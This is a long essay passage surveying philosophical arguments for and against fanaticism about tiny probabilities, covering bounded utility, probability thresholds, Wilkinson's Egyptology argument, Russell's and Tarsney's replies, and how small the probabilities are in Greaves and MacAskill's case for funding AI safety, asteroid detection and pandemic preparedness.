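Timidity requires some strange judgments. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving people is no better, however many people it would save. Now suppose the gamble changes in small steps. After the first change, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100, and otherwise saves 999. After the second, it saves 100,000 people 99 times out of 100, and otherwise 998. Each change looks like an obvious improvement, because it gives a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many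 people and only a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer. But after 1,000 changes, the gamble is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and nothing otherwise. To avoid calling that better than the original, the timid person has to reject at least one of the changes.

### A ceiling on utility

The standard formal way to be timid is to use bounded utility. Each outcome gets a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes but never passes a ceiling. The best gamble is the one with the highest expected utility.

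Suppose that an outcome with n good lives has a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000). Utility then stays below 1, and a million lives have a utility of 0.5. The first eight trades in the chain raise expected utility. The ninth would replace a 92.3% chance of 100 million lives with a 91.4% chance of a billion, which lowers expected utility slightly, from 0.914 to 0.913. Every later trade lowers it further. The one-in-a-million gamble at the end has an expected utility just below that of one sure life.

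The drawback is that enormous differences hardly count near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss between a very long happy life and an hour of misery. If 10¹⁰ years of happiness already comes extremely close to the ceiling, lengthening the happy life from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ years would not be worth adding one second to the misery. The odds are even, so the problem doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. They find a floor under bad outcomes even harder to accept, since additional years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less.

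A person who puts a high ceiling on value can reject fanaticism and still accept gambles with very long odds. For example, if it takes a trillion lives to get halfway to the ceiling, the one-in-a-million gamble in the chain is worth about a million times as much as saving one life for certain.

A ceiling on value can even favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, might therefore be better than one that gives everyone that benefit if the past was good.

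Ordinary risk aversion is not enough to avoid fanaticism. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility theory, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. This reduces the weight given to a small chance of a prize, but not to zero, so a large enough prize still makes the gamble worth taking unless utility has an upper limit.

### Ignoring small probabilities

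In 2019, Bradley Monton defended ignoring probabilities below some threshold. He called this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter.

If the threshold is one in a million, the rule blocks only the last of the 1,375 trades. After 1,374 trades, the chance is still about 1.006 in a million, so the prize counts in full until the final trade reduces its value to nothing. A person who follows the rule would therefore still give up a sure life, or a billion sure lives, for a chance barely better than one in a million. Raising the threshold would stop the chain sooner but would also mean ignoring risks that most people think they should guard against.

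The simple rule also depends on how one describes the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so the rule would ignore them if they were listed separately but might count them if they were described as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem with what they call tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. Tail discounting doesn't depend on the description, but it is still very sensitive to small differences in probability near the threshold. A chance of saving one life can rank at least as high as a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives when their probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent.

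Small risks can also add up, so someone who ignores each small risk of catastrophe may eventually make catastrophe almost inevitable, as Tarsney notes, citing work by Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson. Tail discounting also makes no difference in the kind of case that matters for existential risk. If the chance of extinction is 50% and an action would reduce it very slightly, neither extinction nor survival is in an ignored tail, so the rule gives the same answer as ordinary expected value. Petra Kosonen, who studied these rules in an Oxford doctoral thesis, and Pietro Cibinel have made similar points.

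Monton argues for a threshold on the grounds that people live only once. Maximizing expected value is a good policy for someone who makes the same bet many times, because the results tend toward the average, but nobody lives long enough to average out bets at extreme odds. Wilkinson accepts that this may justify caution about one's own life. He thinks it has less force in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, whose bets can average out collectively. This reply requires an enormous number of people, since if a trillion of them each took a gamble with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning, they would almost certainly all lose. Wilkinson answers in a footnote that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many such decision-makers. He presents this only as a reason to think that Monton's argument isn't decisive.

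### What fanaticism costs

Beckstead and Thomas object to fanaticism about as strongly as they object to timidity. One of their objections to fanaticism comes from the St Petersburg game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The prize for toss n adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. The game is therefore better than any prize you can win from it, so whatever you win, you should want to hand it back and play again. They show that a fanatic can always construct a game like this, even without using expected value theory.

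A fanatic also seems bound to accept Pascal's original wager. If a tiny chance of a sufficiently long happy life is better than any sure finite good, the same chance of an endless one must be at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilization that has become almost certain that an infinite payoff is impossible. It can spend its resources on building a utopia or on looking for an infinite payoff anyway. If its people were fanatics, they would probably keep looking, even as they grew more certain that they would fail. Beckstead and Thomas add that the two goals may conflict less today, because a flourishing civilization is probably also the one best placed to find an infinite payoff if there is one.

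People who think fanaticism is probably false may still have to act on it. One popular view is that people should treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts, giving each moral theory a weight. If one theory with any weight has no ceiling on utility, the weighted sum has no ceiling either, and the person has to act as a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas say one could reasonably take this as an objection to the popular view.

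They endorse none of the three options. They are "not inclined toward" giving up transitivity, but they think a reader could fairly become more confident in that option, since their paper raises new problems only for the others. A blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), responds that formal decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can stop using it without being irrational. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who insists on a complete theory, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between a hospital and a long shot.

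### Wilkinson's defense

Wilkinson defends fanaticism without relying on expected value theory. He assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it, though he says similar arguments work for other views. He also assumes two principles about gambles, transitivity and stochastic dominance. Under stochastic dominance, one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. People with very different attitudes to risk can agree on this. For example, a lottery with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is better than a coin toss between 0 and 1, because it has a two-thirds chance of yielding at least 1, compared with one half for the coin toss, and only the lottery can yield 2.

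Wilkinson doesn't give much weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to distrust the feeling, but they also apply to some of the arguments for fanaticism. Nobody has much feeling for the difference between 10⁴⁰⁰ and 10⁴⁰¹ lives, and the chain of trades depends on judging that the larger number is worth a lower chance.

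One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose an anti-fanatic holds that no one-in-a-million gamble, whatever the prize, is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Suppose also that a one-in-a-million chance of saving some number of lives, N, is better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the number of lives in both options by 1,000 seemingly shouldn't change which is better. But then a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000N lives is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, which the anti-fanatic denies.

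The anti-fanatic could answer that no such gamble is better than a sure benefit, however small. But then there must be a sudden drop somewhere between certainty and one in a million. No prize at a probability just below the drop would be better than a trivial benefit at a probability just above it, however close the two probabilities are. Bounded utility avoids this drop by letting scale matter, while a probability threshold keeps scale from mattering and produces the drop.

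Someone who favors bounded utility may accept that scale matters. Wilkinson says it is incoherent for extra units of moral value to be worth less and less, but a person can agree that every life adds the same value and still be more cautious about gambles involving very large numbers of lives.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson thinks the strongest arguments are about events that nobody can affect. These arguments adapt an old objection to the view that we should maximize *average* well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect the average, and most people think this is absurd.

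Bounded utility has the same problem. In the earlier example, n good lives have a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000). If nobody else ever lives, creating a million good lives for certain has a higher expected utility than a 50% chance of creating ten million, 0.50 compared with 0.45. But if there were also ten million good lives in ancient Egypt, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.93 compared with 0.92. Neither option affects Egypt, yet you would need to study ancient Egypt to know which is better. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection with distant galaxies, showing that, for a timid person, a prospect of creating a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability can fail to be better because of what might be happening in a galaxy beyond anyone's reach.

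An anti-fanatic might try to avoid this by accepting what Wilkinson calls background independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes which option is better. Probability thresholds can satisfy this principle, but Wilkinson shows that an anti-fanatic who accepts it still has trouble when the background value is uncertain.

Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number, and you don't know how much value the past contained. For any given total value, saving one life makes the difference to whether the world reaches it only if the world would otherwise fall short by one life or less. The gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of making up almost any shortfall. If your uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, a shortfall of one life or less is under a millionth as likely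 as a larger one, so the gamble is more likely to bring the world to that total. When this is true of every total, stochastic dominance implies that the gamble is better, even for someone who would refuse it if they knew what the past was like.

The uncertainty must be very wide. Wilkinson uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails that extend without limit toward both terrible and wonderful pasts. In this example, the middle half of the distribution would have to span at least two million lives. He grants that we may know too much about ancient Egypt for the argument to apply there. But he cites another argument of Tarsney's, that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough in many cases where the chance of success is at least one in a billion, and probably in some where it is lower. If that is right, many people who reject fanaticism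 should still accept some gambles that are very unlikely to succeed.

Wilkinson's Indology objection moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley civilization, a Bronze Age society about which historians know even less than about Egypt. An anti-fanatic could spend years researching how well its people lived. By background independence, they would conclude that the gamble was no better than the sure life, whatever they found. Yet before doing the research, they must say that the gamble is better, even though they know for certain that the research would change their mind. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational, and worse than fanaticism.

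Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill cite Wilkinson's paper in defense of strong longtermism, but fanaticism alone doesn't settle any real decision. A reader commenting on a plain-language *Summary* of the paper pointed out that longtermists need a stronger claim. Fanaticism implies that at any given odds, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble. Physics limits the size of the real future, however, and showing that it is large enough requires a rule for weighing odds against prizes, such as expected value theory. Wilkinson thinks his arguments make that theory more plausible by removing a common objection to it, but he doesn't derive the theory from them.

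### Russell's objections

Russell argues that the Indology objection also applies to fanatics. Suppose a fanatic can play either of two St Petersburg-style games, and one has slightly better prizes. By stochastic dominance, that game is better. But once the fanatic has played it and seen the result, they will have won some finite prize, and the unplayed game is better than any finite prize. So they prefer the better game now, while knowing for certain that they will wish they had chosen the other. If it is irrational to hold a preference that you know you would lose by learning more, fanatics are irrational too. Russell proves that the general principle behind the Indology argument, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false.

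Russell raises a similar problem for the argument from distant galaxies, which relies on the general principle that if one gamble is better than another, it remains better whatever is going on elsewhere. Let W be a St Petersburg game that pays in happy lives. Let X and Y be games with the same odds as W but one life fewer in every prize, so that W is better than either. By the principle, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. Russell then links the games with one extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X pays one life and Y pays twice W's prize minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. Each game alone still has the right odds, but together they always pay exactly twice what W pays, which is also what two copies of W pay. The principle therefore implies that something is better than itself.

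The fanatic can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell asks what could justify the restriction. The original motivation for the principle was that faraway events are irrelevant to what we should do, which has nothing to do with the number of possible outcomes. He also builds a new argument from weaker principles, including background independence, for the conclusion that fanaticism must be true of either enormous gains or enormous losses. He doesn't fully trust that argument either, and he thinks it is too early for anyone to be confident about fanaticism.

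Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) replied that the premises of the Egyptology argument can be defended against Russell and against similar objections by Zachary Goodsell, and that the argument is still compelling. The debate has continued in *Ethics*, which had published Wilkinson's original defense, with Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) in the January 2025 issue.

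### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues against anti-fanatics in his narrower sense, who think that reason *requires* us to refuse long shots. If they also refuse bets that offer only a small change in probability, as he thinks they should, their preferences become cyclic. The paper does not defend fanaticism itself.

Suppose an anti-fanatic holds that one extra life for certain is always better than raising the probability of any better outcome by one in a million. Imagine a lottery with a million equally likely tickets, in which 1,000,001 people will live whichever ticket comes up. The first trade on offer adds one life to the result for every ticket, then takes 1,000,001 lives away from the result for ticket 1. The anti-fanatic accepts, because the trade gives a sure improvement in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of a large loss. The next trade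 does the same with ticket 2, and so on through all the tickets. By the end, each ticket has gained a million lives and lost 1,000,001. The anti-fanatic considered every trade an improvement, but the final result is definitely worse, because exactly 1,000,000 people will live whichever ticket comes up, one fewer than at the start.

Apart from anti-fanaticism itself, the argument assumes very little:

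- Any outcome could be at least slightly better or worse.
- A better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse outcome for certain.
- Preferences should not go round in a circle.

The argument doesn't need expected value theory, or even full transitivity. Tarsney thinks the ban on circular preferences is the easiest of the three to deny. He admits that the circle may be very long, at least 10¹⁵ steps for someone who ignores only differences smaller than one in 10¹⁵, which would make it hard for anyone to exploit. He still considers circular preferences a serious drawback.

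So bounded utility and tail discounting, which don't produce circular preferences, can't be anti-fanatical in every case. A person who is already likely to get an outcome near the ceiling may prefer a tiny increase in its probability to a sure improvement, because the improvement would probably come on top of that outcome, where it counts for little. Tarsney describes a fully anti-fanatical rule, which rejects every such trade but produces circular preferences. It compares two options at each point in their ranges, from the worst result to the best, and ignores any advantage that covers only a tiny part of the range, however large the advantage is.

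He thinks people may still refuse long shots. In the view he calls permissivism, a person may have no preference between a sure good and a long shot, without regarding them as equally good. They can then refuse one long shot after another, as long as they remember their earlier choices and stop before those choices add up to a certain loss. In the lottery, they could accept 999,999 trades and would have to decline the last. The view never requires people to refuse a long shot, so taking one isn't a mistake either.

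Tarsney recommends permissivism only to people who find fanaticism hard to believe. He gives no other reason to prefer permissivism to fanaticism, and he does not answer the arguments of Wilkinson and the others.

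## How small the probabilities are in the published case for longtermism

Strong longtermism could be true even if fanaticism is false. If $1 billion had a one-in-ten chance of securing a good future for trillions of people, an anti-fanatic could call it money well spent. Whether longtermists rely on tiny probabilities therefore depends on the numbers they use. The main set comes from *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), a GPI working paper. A version of it appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), published by Oxford University Press.

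Greaves and MacAskill claim that in today's most important decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (from about 100 years from now), and does much more good there than in the near future. They have in mind decisions about how a society or a donor should spend money that can go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. They don't deny that helping people today does a lot of good. They also argue that people *ought* to choose the options that are best for the far future, because the stakes are very high and the personal sacrifices comparatively small.

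Other statements of the view differ in scope. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley apply the claim to "many situations" in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true.

Greaves and MacAskill need only one way of spending money that does far more for the far future than the best spending does for the near future to support the thesis. Their benchmark for the near future is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They measure value by total welfare and rank options by expected value. They think the argument would still hold under most changes to these assumptions, but say that one, about how to treat very small probabilities, may be essential.

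### One chance in a trillion

Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence about how much good AI safety work does. They say that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI between 1% and 10%, and cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%. They think that even a highly conservative person should accept a 0.1% chance over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The programme's chance is then

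0.1% × 1% = 0.001%,

or one in 100,000. A $100 donation is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so if every dollar contributes equally, the marginal chance is one in a trillion.

The value of that chance depends on how many people would live if humanity avoided catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future lives: a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which leaves out space settlement and conscious computers. They multiply each by one in a trillion and find that $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion, a million or 100 lives, respectively. Even 100 lives is 4,000 times what the same money achieves when spent on bednets.

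AI safety would still match bednets even if the future were far smaller. Greaves and MacAskill don't calculate the break-even point, but it follows from their inputs. Dividing 0.025 lives by one in a trillion gives 25 billion expected lives, or two and a half centuries of people at the 10 billion lives per century they assume for a humanity confined to Earth. A tie isn't enough for strong longtermism, which requires the far future to matter many times more, but 2,500 years of people would give AI safety a tenfold lead.

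Suppose future people don't count at all, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. (Greaves and MacAskill's definition also covers outcomes as bad as extinction in which people survive, such as permanent rule by an AI with bad goals.) On their inputs, a $100 donation then saves 8 billion × one in a trillion, or 0.008 lives, about a third of the bednet figure. So with these cautious inputs, the case for AI safety over bednets depends on counting future generations, though not many of them.

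With less cautious inputs, the case for longtermism doesn't need an astronomical number of future people. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, at the bottom of the expert range, and everything else stays the same, $100 saves an expected 0.08 lives among people alive today, about three times the bednet figure. At 10%, which Yudkowsky considered too low, it saves 0.8. But even then, the chance that the $100 prevents the catastrophe is only one in ten billion, and someone who refuses to act on one chance in a trillion might well refuse to act on that too.

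The weakest input is probably the claim that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill cite surveys for the chance of catastrophe, but they rely only on their own judgment for what the money would achieve. They also say the argument depends on how neglected the work is. In 2021, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

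Greaves and MacAskill describe a case in which bednets would save more lives in expectation. Suppose the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and $1 billion would avert 0.001% of such catastrophes. Then $100 has one chance in 10¹⁷ of averting a catastrophe and saves 0.001 lives in expectation, a twenty-fifth as many as bednets would. They think it would be unreasonable to hold all three beliefs, though they admit that this is contentious and call for more research on the numbers.

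Bednets do better here only because the assumed number of future lives is fairly small. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the same one-in-10¹⁷ chance is worth 10 lives in expectation, 400 times as much as bednets, even though spending the full $1 billion would have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting catastrophe. Someone who accepts the larger estimates and always maximizes expected value would therefore have to fund AI safety at odds most people would find absurd.

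### Asteroids and pandemics

AI gives Greaves and MacAskill their highest probabilities. Their example of asteroids rests on better evidence, but the probabilities are much smaller. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and found all asteroids at least 10 kilometers across in over 99% of the sky. The chance that an asteroid of that size hits Earth in the next 100 years is now about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that with advance warning, efforts to deflect the asteroid and to prepare shelters and food would reduce that risk by 5%. The chance that finding the remaining asteroids would avert extinction is therefore

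1/150,000,000 × 1% × 5% ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹²,

or about three chances in a trillion. That is the chance for the whole programme, which would cost up to $1.2 billion. In their AI estimate, a donation of about $330 has the same chance of averting catastrophe.

Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless count the asteroid programme in favor of strong longtermism on two of their three estimates. On the main estimate, $100 spent on the programme saves 300,000 lives in expectation. On the low estimate it saves 0.3, which is 12 times the bednet figure. Bednets save more lives only on the restricted estimate, where the programme saves 0.00003.

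The same $1.2 billion would buy enough bednets to save about 300,000 people, if their cost-effectiveness held at that scale. Even if any impact would kill everyone on Earth and the programme were certain to prevent it, a 1 in 150 million chance of saving 8 billion people saves only about 53 lives in expectation. So preferring the programme to bednets means being willing to let roughly 300,000 people die for a 1 in 300 billion chance of preserving a vast future. A person could do that and still reject fanaticism, but someone who ignores changes in probability of less than one in a billion would have to choose the bednets.

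Pandemics fall in between. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that a pandemic causes extinction in the next 100 years at about 1 in 22,000, based on an average of the lower of several published estimates. They use a deliberately conservative cost of $250 billion for strengthening healthcare systems, which would reduce that risk by 1%. The programme therefore has about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of averting extinction.

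The table below compares the four programmes. Greaves and MacAskill give the lives saved per $100, and the chances for pandemics and asteroids follow from their inputs.

| Programme | Cost | Chance that the whole programme averts catastrophe | Lives per $100 if 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
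| Stronger healthcare systems | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | $71 million | 1 in 3 billion | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100 however many people live in the future. On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only future project that beats them, because the Spaceguard money has already been spent. The argument for AI safety relies less than the others on tiny probabilities and enormous populations, but it also has the least evidence for its numbers.

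### The chance that the future is enormous

The estimates of future lives also include small probabilities, because they are averages over possible futures. Greaves and MacAskill consider scenarios that range from 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest scenarios dominate the average. For example, even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way with 10³⁶ lives adds 10³² to the expected number.

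They argue that it would be overconfident to rule such futures out, since no known scientific obstacle prevents them. They ask readers to imagine looking into the future and seeing that civilization has spread across many solar systems. If that would be less surprising than winning the lottery, then its probability is well above one in a million, which is more than their main estimate needs.

Even so, they worry that tiny probabilities of highly speculative futures would drive the whole case if they used only the main estimate, so they also offer the lower estimates. But the low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives can have the same problem. As an illustration, they say it could come from a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the solar system and produces 10²⁷ lives. A $100 donation to AI safety would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting catastrophe, and the future it saved would have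 a one-in-a-billion chance of being that large. The million lives it saves in expectation would then come from a one-in-10²¹ chance of saving 10²⁷.

The restricted estimate assumes that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion people living in each century. A longtermist who dismisses scenarios involving galaxies can therefore still accept the argument for AI safety.

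Nick Bostrom made a much more extreme comparison in a 2013 paper that Greaves and MacAskill cite. He took an estimate of how many lives a technologically mature civilization could support and gave it only a 1% chance of being right. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

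That reduction is one in 10²⁰, so the comparison holds only if the expected future contains at least 10⁴⁰ lives. The same reduction would be worth 10,000 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate and a millionth of a life on their restricted estimate. Bostrom was calculating the value of a small reduction in risk, not estimating what any project could achieve. His comparison justifies funding a project with such a small effect only if people should always maximize expected value, even at those odds. Four years earlier, he had used the story of the mugger to show how strange that rule can be.

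### Greaves and MacAskill on fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill discuss the fanaticism objection in a short section near the end of their paper. They concede that any one action to reduce extinction risk is very unlikely to make a significant difference. They illustrate the worry with a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. They say it intuitively seems at least permissible to save the 1,000.

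The gamble in this example has the same odds and prize as a $100 donation to AI safety on their low estimate. But the sure alternative in the example saves 1,000 lives, while $100 of bednets saves 0.025. Someone who rejects the gamble because it sacrifices those 1,000 lives could therefore still make the donation, but not someone who rejects it because one in a trillion is too small a probability to act on.

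They call the objection "one of the most plausible ways" in which their argument might fail. They first reply that rejecting fanaticism may have unacceptable implications, relying on Beckstead and Thomas's case against timidity. They don't treat this reply as decisive. They describe research on alternatives to fanaticism as "embryonic" and say that nobody can yet settle the question with confidence. *In Defence of Moderation*, another GPI working paper, defends one such alternative on the grounds that fanatics also face the more general difficulties.

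Their second reply is that the probabilities might not be small enough for the objection to apply. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt on those trips. A helmet prevents only some deaths, so it reduces the risk by even less than one in a million. The AI programme has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, about ten times the risk of death on either trip.

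This reply works for AI, but not for their other examples. The probability for the healthcare programme is a little below one in a million, and the probability for the search for the remaining asteroids is 300,000 times smaller than one in a million. Strong longtermism avoids relying on very small probabilities only if their AI estimate, or something like it, is right.

The reply also works only for large amounts of money. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a $10,000 donation would reduce the risk by one in ten billion. (They say this assumes a $10 billion programme, but the figure follows from the $1 billion they use elsewhere.) They doubt that anyone will find an everyday decision that depends on such a small probability without seeming fanatical. Their closest example is putting on a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which might reduce the risk of death by one in a billion, and they admit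 that people may do this for other reasons. They accept that for someone who takes the objection seriously, the probabilities may be too small for an individual even if they are large enough for a society.

That is a substantial concession, because they argue earlier in the paper that strong longtermism applies to individual donors in much the same way. They resolve the tension by trusting their judgment about society and distrusting intuitions about very low probabilities, as Wilkinson does. This seems reasonable up to a point, since a hundred thousand donations of $10,000 make up the $1 billion, and it would be odd if the total were worth giving and none of the donations were. But someone could equally start from the donations and conclude that the total isn't worth giving either.

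Greaves and MacAskill "tentatively conclude" that worries about fanaticism do not undermine their argument. At the end of the paper, they list fanaticism among the argument's three weakest points, along with the cost-effectiveness numbers and the difficulty of knowing how our actions affect the far future. They do not endorse fanaticism in the paper, and their argument does not need it for a society choosing how to spend $1 billion on AI safety. For a $10,000 donor, the argument requires expected value reasoning to hold at a probability of one in ten billion, which is still a much weaker claim than fanaticism.

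### Tarsney's model of a future that may not last

Greaves and MacAskill take the expected number of future lives as given. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, looks more closely at how long the benefits of preventing a catastrophe would last. He compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries, where it would provide about 10,000 additional years of healthy life.

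Tarsney starts with a very low estimate of how much a million dollars can reduce existential risk. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of the total, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney thinks this is almost certainly far too pessimistic. Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures imply that the same amount would raise the chance by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times more.

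The money achieves less if something else would soon have destroyed civilization anyway, or if another civilization would have replaced a lost one. Call the yearly rate of such events r. If people stay on Earth and live about 6 billion years of healthy life between them each year, the $1 million is worth roughly

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000 ÷ r

years of healthy life. If r is one in 10,000, that comes to 1.2 years, far less than the 10,000 from public health. Reducing existential risk wins only if r is below about one in 80 million, and Tarsney thinks it would take a lot of optimism to assume that.

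The case for longtermism is stronger if people settle other stars. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance traveled, so a civilization that lasts longer becomes much larger. In this version, reducing existential risk has the higher expected value if r is below about one in 7,400. Tarsney finds an r that low plausible but not obvious.

He then gets a very different result by allowing for uncertainty about which future will happen. He thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement less than a one in 1,000 chance. If settlement happens, he would give at least a one in 1,000 chance to r being one in a million or lower, and at least a one-in-a-million chance to a future in which computers powered by whole stars run vast numbers of happy simulated minds. If the last two are independent, the chance of all three is only one in a trillion, but that is enough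 to make reducing existential risk over 100 billion times better than public health.

Nearly all of that advantage depends on two very unlikely things both happening. The $1 million has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ probability of making the difference to humanity's survival, and the future must then turn out to be the one-in-a-trillion kind, which brings the combined probability to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probability of the simulated minds, or of spaceships fast enough for his most optimistic case, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considered this overconfident, but he admits that his own figures are partly subjective. For anyone who agrees with the reviewer, the simulated minds add practically nothing to the expected value.

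Tarsney suggests a rough test of how Pascalian a choice is. Like tail discounting, it ignores outcomes at both extremes, and it measures how much probability has to be ignored before a different option comes out ahead. On some plausible assumptions, he thinks the advantage of reducing existential risk could depend on outcomes with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. If someone more optimistic thinks that $1 million has a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference, and that a large and stable interstellar civilization is more likely than not, they might have to ignore probabilities of 10⁻⁸ or more to change the result. He warns against taking either number too literally.

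Some of the difference comes from how cautious an author tries to be. Tarsney chose pessimistic inputs to show that the case for longtermism could hold even with them, as Greaves and MacAskill did with their 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe. The lower the chance of success an author assumes, the more the conclusion depends on an enormous future. A longtermist who used best guesses would often rely much less on tiny probabilities, but would have to defend those guesses.

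Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds up well if people are willing to maximize expected value however small the probabilities. If they aren't, he thinks a serious worry remains, because on some reasonable views of the world the case depends very heavily on minuscule probabilities. He thinks uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe, to which Wilkinson also appeals, is probably great enough that even an anti-fanatic must put existential risk first when doing so maximizes expected value. But he calls cases like the $1 million grant borderline, because other reasonable estimates could reverse the conclusion.

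## The charge of inconsistency and the reply that the views are compatible

Critics who call the AI risk movement inconsistent usually have four claims in mind, and people in the movement have made all of them:

1. Tiny probabilities should not drive decisions, however large the prize.
2. Work on AI risk does more good than work on other causes, such as malaria.
3. It does more good because humanity's future could be astronomically valuable.
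4. Any one person or donation has only a tiny chance of making the difference.

Suppose someone gives $100 to AI safety instead of buying bednets, because the future could be astronomically valuable. If the $100 has only a tiny chance of making a difference, the donor has let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit decide where the money goes, which the first claim rules out. To be consistent, the donor has to drop or qualify at least one of the four claims.

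People disagree about which of the four claims to change. Yudkowsky came close to making all four in a 2013 comment, and he avoids a contradiction by applying the ban on tiny probabilities to whole programmes rather than single dollars. Wilkinson rejects the ban, and Greaves and MacAskill doubt that it is right. Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, argues for AI work without relying on the value of the distant future. Rob Wiblin, a well-known figure in effective altruism, denies that the chances are tiny. Critics of the movement mostly reject the claim that AI work does more good than other causes.

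All of these positions avoid the contradiction, at least in theory. The charge applies to people who held all four claims without qualification, and there is some evidence that such people existed.

### Eight lives per dollar

In 2009, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, gave a talk that included a rough calculation of how much good its work might do. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the event that she used figures of 7% and about 7 billion lives. The 7% was the chance that current work on AI safety saves everyone, though the reporter guessed it was the chance of the world ending. It came from the four-step calculation that Yudkowsky later defended.

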